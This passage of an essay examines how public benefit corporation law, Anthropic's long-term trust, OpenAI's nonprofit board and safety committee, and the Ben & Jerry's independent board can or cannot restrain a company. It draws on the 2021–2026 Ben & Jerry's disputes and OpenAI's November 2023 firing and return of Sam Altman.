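Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it is "required to balance" the three interests. Morley and colleagues, lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, wrote in 2023 that the PBC form "allows" directors to pursue all three. The S-1 is closer to the statute's wording, but "allows" better describes what directors can expect in court.

Critics of the public benefit corporation think that permitting directors to consider the public is not enough, and Anthropic agreed when it introduced the trust in 2023. It wrote that the form gave its board "legal latitude" to consider the wider effects of releasing a model, but did not make the directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to put the public's interests first. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Even then, a board could lawfully decide against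 the public benefit, as long as it was informed and had no conflicts of interest.

Defenders answer that permission is what a careful board needs. The board of an ordinary corporation has to justify delaying a release in terms of the company's long-run value, which is difficult when the real reason is that the release would make shareholders richer and other people less safe.

In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a defense that the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The founders wanted to protect the site's community-minded culture, and the court ruled against them because they were not trying to increase the company's value for its stockholders. PBC directors, by contrast, can write their real reason in the minutes, and employees who want more caution can argue for it openly.

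This permission probably matters less in everyday decisions than its defenders suggest. In the founders' letter that opens its S-1, Anthropic said it had held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." An ordinary company could have defended the same choice on commercial grounds. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, explains that Anthropic's biggest customers are businesses such as banks and drugmakers, which pay for trust and predictability. The PBC form matters more when a company has no such commercial argument, for example if a developer decided never to release a very profitable model, or sold itself to the safer of two buyers for less money.

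The critics have the better argument from the public's standpoint, because the statute does very little to correct a careless board. But a company can strengthen the duty through its charter. Delaware law lets a PBC's charter treat a failure to balance interests as bad faith, which could make directors pay damages. The charter can also require the company to publish its benefit statement, issue it more often and have an outside body certify its progress. OpenAI has gone further in one respect. Its directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, a rule the company accepted under pressure from two attorneys general.

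Publishing a certified statement every year would be a small burden for a frontier developer, but personal liability for directors would be harder to accept. Good candidates might refuse to join a board if a judge could decide years later, knowing what had gone wrong, that they should have voted against releasing a model.

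## Whether trustees and nonprofit boards can stop a company

Courts rarely overrule a careless board, so OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that guards the company's mission and can replace directors. Such bodies have twice fought investors in public, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's from 2021 and at OpenAI in November 2023. Both lost, despite having considerable formal power.

### What Ben & Jerry's risk means

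Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little. A company needs its investors' money, a chief executive people will follow, and its employees, who often own stock. Defying all of them might wreck the company, so the guardian gives in. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. They use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the chance that guardians both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what their mission requires.

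Their explanation is about incentives. Shareholders who lose money can vote out the directors responsible. A self-appointed guardian has no money at stake and answers only to fellow guardians, so faces few consequences for a serious mistake. A bonus can't easily fix this because nobody agrees on how to measure a benefit to humanity. A guardian can also confuse a personal cause with the mission, or start a fight without knowing how to win it.

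Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could seriously conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey needs dividends to run a school, so its interests mostly match those of other shareholders. A trust also controls the clothing company Patagonia, but Patagonia has no outside investors.

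Their preferred remedy is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They expect investors to use it rarely, because guardians will know about it and avoid provoking them. They also warn regulators not to count on guardians, because few companies will adopt them voluntarily, and a guardian who makes one company abandon a dangerous project achieves little if a competitor picks it up.

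Fried and Reiter used Anthropic's failsafe, as it stood in spring 2026, as their model. If Mowshowitz has read the S-1 correctly, the IPO transferred control of it from outside investors to the founders and employees. The failsafe still limits the trustees' power, but it no longer protects the people whose losses worried Fried and Reiter.

### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and the consumer goods group Unilever bought it the next year. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an independent board of eleven directors and appointed two of them. The other nine chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of the nine only if a majority of them asked it to.

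The Ben & Jerry's board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block uses of the trademark and directed charitable giving. Unilever controlled nearly everything else, including finance, operations and the choice of chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open.

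In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company announced that it would not renew the license of its Israeli partner, Avi Zinger, when the license expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors objected to that promise, but the website staff reported to the chief executive, so the board had to issue its own statement through NBC.

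At least six US states moved to sell their pension funds' Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value that month at almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Both figures probably overstate the cost of the dispute, because investors also learned that July that rising commodity prices were cutting into Unilever's profit margins.

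In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, whose license the board had tried to end. He got ownership of the business and permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued Unilever in turn and won a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The boycott clearly backfired, as Fried and Reiter argue, but the directors did get something for the cause they cared about. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers.)

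### How the owner emptied the board

In November 2024 the Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again, accusing it of withholding payments and of censoring statements about Gaza, and later about Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the board. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum, which now owns Ben & Jerry's.

Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years' service and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. By January 2026 the board had two members left, both with links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

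Under the merger agreement, Unilever "shall not" remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors ask in writing, as Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) points out. Magnum achieved the same result as removal by changing who was eligible to serve. It calls its changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" in a statement carried by VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

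On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth. He found that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

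Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their work on causes such as civil rights and free speech. Cohen says the company appointed them improperly, while its spokesperson told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that it was following the merger agreement.

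The company also plans to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, its charitable arm, which received about $5 million a year until Unilever cut off the money in June 2025, saying the trustees had resisted an audit. The foundation expects to suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court (FoodBev Media, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation may suspend operations amid Magnum Ice Cream Company dispute*). Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her duties, and her lawyer said this was part of a campaign to intimidate her (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

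Fried and Reiter think the board had too much freedom. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues nearly the reverse, that the structure left the mission exposed to a parent company with other aims. Later events fit the article better. The board could announce a boycott, but it did not control the staff or assets it needed to carry one out, and the company's owner eventually rewrote the rules on who could serve on it.

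The case is weaker evidence that AI guardians would misuse their power. Fried and Reiter themselves think the boycott fell outside the social mission that the merger agreement protected, whereas stopping a dangerous AI model would be the central part of an AI guardian's job.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more legal power than the board at Ben & Jerry's. It controlled the for-profit company outright and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Its six members were Altman, Brockman (the chair), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation. Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley decided to remove Altman.

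At noon on Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board told Sam Altman by video call that he had lost his job as chief executive and his board seat. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, found out only minutes beforehand. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

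Microsoft publicly supported the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return, and by Saturday other investors, led by Thrive Capital, were pressing for it too. Thrive had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which meant many employees also stood to lose a lot of money. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board’s mission."

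On Sunday the directors told employees that they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They had reportedly also approached Dario Amodei about taking the job and merging Anthropic with OpenAI, but he had declined. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, would join it to lead a new AI research team.

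On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

The board gave in late on Tuesday evening, San Francisco time. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until the following March. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, and the other directors left. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

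### Why the board fired Altman

The directors said they no longer trusted Altman, and later testimony supports that. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence had come from Murati. Gioino notes that former directors also testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. The jury did not rule on whether the directors were right.

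It is much less clear that a particular danger alarmed the directors. Fried and Reiter cite reports that Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. They also cite reports that the board did not know about ChatGPT until after its release. But Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the firing. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Fried and Reiter think safety was probably part of the motive, though they allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

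There is stronger evidence that the directors lost trust in the chief executive than that any specific safety concern alarmed them. But lost trust is also a safety problem, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company's models and can't oversee safety properly once they stop believing him.

Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while safety-minded directors and researchers left. That is plausible, but Sutskever left six months later and Murati after ten months, and nobody knows whether they would have left anyway. Investors suffered no lasting harm, since OpenAI was worth about ten times as much by 2026. Toner and McCauley drew on their defeat to argue in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies should not govern themselves, because profit incentives are too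 strong.

### What a guardian needs besides a vote

A guardian first needs information, preferably information that it can show to others. OpenAI's directors had Sutskever's memo in 2023 but never gave the staff a detailed explanation, so employees had little reason to take their side. The foundation is now better placed to get information, because Kolter and Christiano can observe the company's board meetings and know enough about AI to question what they hear. Anthropic's trustees have a right to ask for information, but none of them has comparable expertise. They could partly make up for this by having an outside evaluator such as METR report to them directly.

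After OpenAI's board acted in 2023, it had to hold out while investors and employees organized against it. Delay instead helps a guardian that can block a release beforehand, because the company has to persuade it to allow the release. OpenAI's safety committee has that power. Anthropic's trust can only change the directors, who then decide whether to act, and it left one of its board seats empty for at least four months in 2026. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei, the company would have to announce the change within four business days, and its shares would be trading the whole time.

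Losing the staff's support hurt OpenAI's board most in 2023. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible because they could move together to a company that already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Anthropic's staff is much larger than OpenAI's was, so a competitor would find it harder to absorb in a weekend, and none is known to have similar rights to Claude. But Anthropic's employees, unlike OpenAI's in 2023, can watch the value of their stock fall minute by minute. Much would depend on the reason for the dispute, since employees who might revolt over an unexplained firing could well support a guardian who showed them that a model was dangerous.

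Money is a smaller problem for Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation than it was in 2023, when OpenAI relied on Microsoft for funds and computing power. Anthropic has raised enough cash from share sales to survive a long dispute with investors, but the trust has little money of its own. Fried and Reiter understand that it gets a modest amount from Anthropic for its expenses, so in a long legal fight with the company, it might have to ask Anthropic to pay its lawyers. The OpenAI Foundation has a stake worth roughly $190 billion, but nearly all of that wealth depends on the company it is supposed to restrain.

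Neither OpenAI's nonprofit board nor Anthropic's trustees have an obvious replacement for the chief executive. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days in 2023, and the two the board chose could not keep the staff. Brockman, whom Lichtenberg describes as OpenAI's leader in waiting, resigned in protest when the board fired Altman that year. At Anthropic the natural successors are the other co-founders, including Amodei's sister. An outsider there would have to run a company where the founders still held a majority of the general vote.

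The power to block a single release is much easier to use than the power to fire the chief executive, because nobody has to be replaced. This is the best argument for OpenAI's design over Anthropic's, but the advantage is weaker than it looks because most of the people who hold this power also sit on the company's board.

The Ben & Jerry's ruling suggests that trustees and nonprofit boards also need the right to go to court. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both appear to have it. The foundation is a party to the contract that gives its committee a veto. The trust is a stockholder, and Delaware law lets any stockholder ask a judge to decide quickly who lawfully sits on the board. A dispute over whether the company had to hold back a model would probably take much longer. The Ben & Jerry's directors sued in November 2024 and were still waiting for a decision on their remaining claims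 two years later.

### Guardians who rarely intervene

Defenders of guardians reply that a good one seldom has to act visibly. If OpenAI's managers expect the safety committee to demand another month of testing, they may schedule that month themselves, and the committee will then approve the release without comment. Outsiders would see a committee that never objects, even though it had delayed the model by a month.

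Fried and Reiter use the same reasoning when they praise Anthropic's kill switch, which they expect to restrain the trustees even if no one uses it. The first two decades at Ben & Jerry's also give this reasoning some support. If the board's account is accurate, the board saved a factory, and hardly anyone outside the company would have known.

If a guardian never intervenes, executives may be deterred by it or may simply be ignoring it. Deterrence works only if they believe that the guardian would act and might win, and the events at OpenAI in November 2023 gave them good reason to doubt that it could win. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's present directors to be cautious for some time. The company presumably chose them partly because they would behave differently from their predecessors, and competitors have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less for the public. Fried and Reiter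 think the risk of another confrontation grows over the decades, as the board passes to people whose behavior can't be predicted now.

Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee twice asked for delays and got them, which gives it the better record so far. Nobody has published similar evidence about Anthropic's trust. Anthropic has held back models and delayed training, and its trustees may have encouraged this in private. But its founders say they favor caution anyway, so these decisions don't show what would happen if the trustees wanted to stop something and the founders didn't.

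Each guardian could easily produce better evidence by reporting once a year, without naming the models, how often it had asked for changes, how often the company had refused, and how many releases had been delayed as a result. The OpenAI Foundation already has to publish an annual report under its agreements with the states, whereas Kolter's figures became public only because Musk sued.
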